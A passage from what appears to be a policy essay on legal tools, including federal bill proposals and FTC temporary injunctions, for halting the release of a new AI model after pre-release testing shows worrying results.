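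If the result were 22 out of 200, the agency would probably ask for another two weeks. The judge should then ask what the extra time would add, because otherwise a short halt could easily become a long one. If the older model does just as well in 200 attempts, holding back the new one protects almost nobody.

The three federal proposals are poorly suited to this case. The Kill Switch Act wouldn't apply, because nothing has happened outside a test. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop the release for up to 45 days, but only after determining, at least provisionally, that three simulated successes made a catastrophe imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge of much the same thing.

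The Federal Trade Commission can already seek a short court-approved halt by asking a federal judge for a temporary injunction against a company it has reason to believe is breaking, or about to break, a law the commission enforces. The injunction ends if the commission doesn't start formal proceedings within the period the judge sets, which can't exceed 20 days. If a developer had publicly promised not to release a model before outside testers had finished with it, the commission could argue that an early release would be deceptive, but it would be much harder to stop a developer that had made no such promise.
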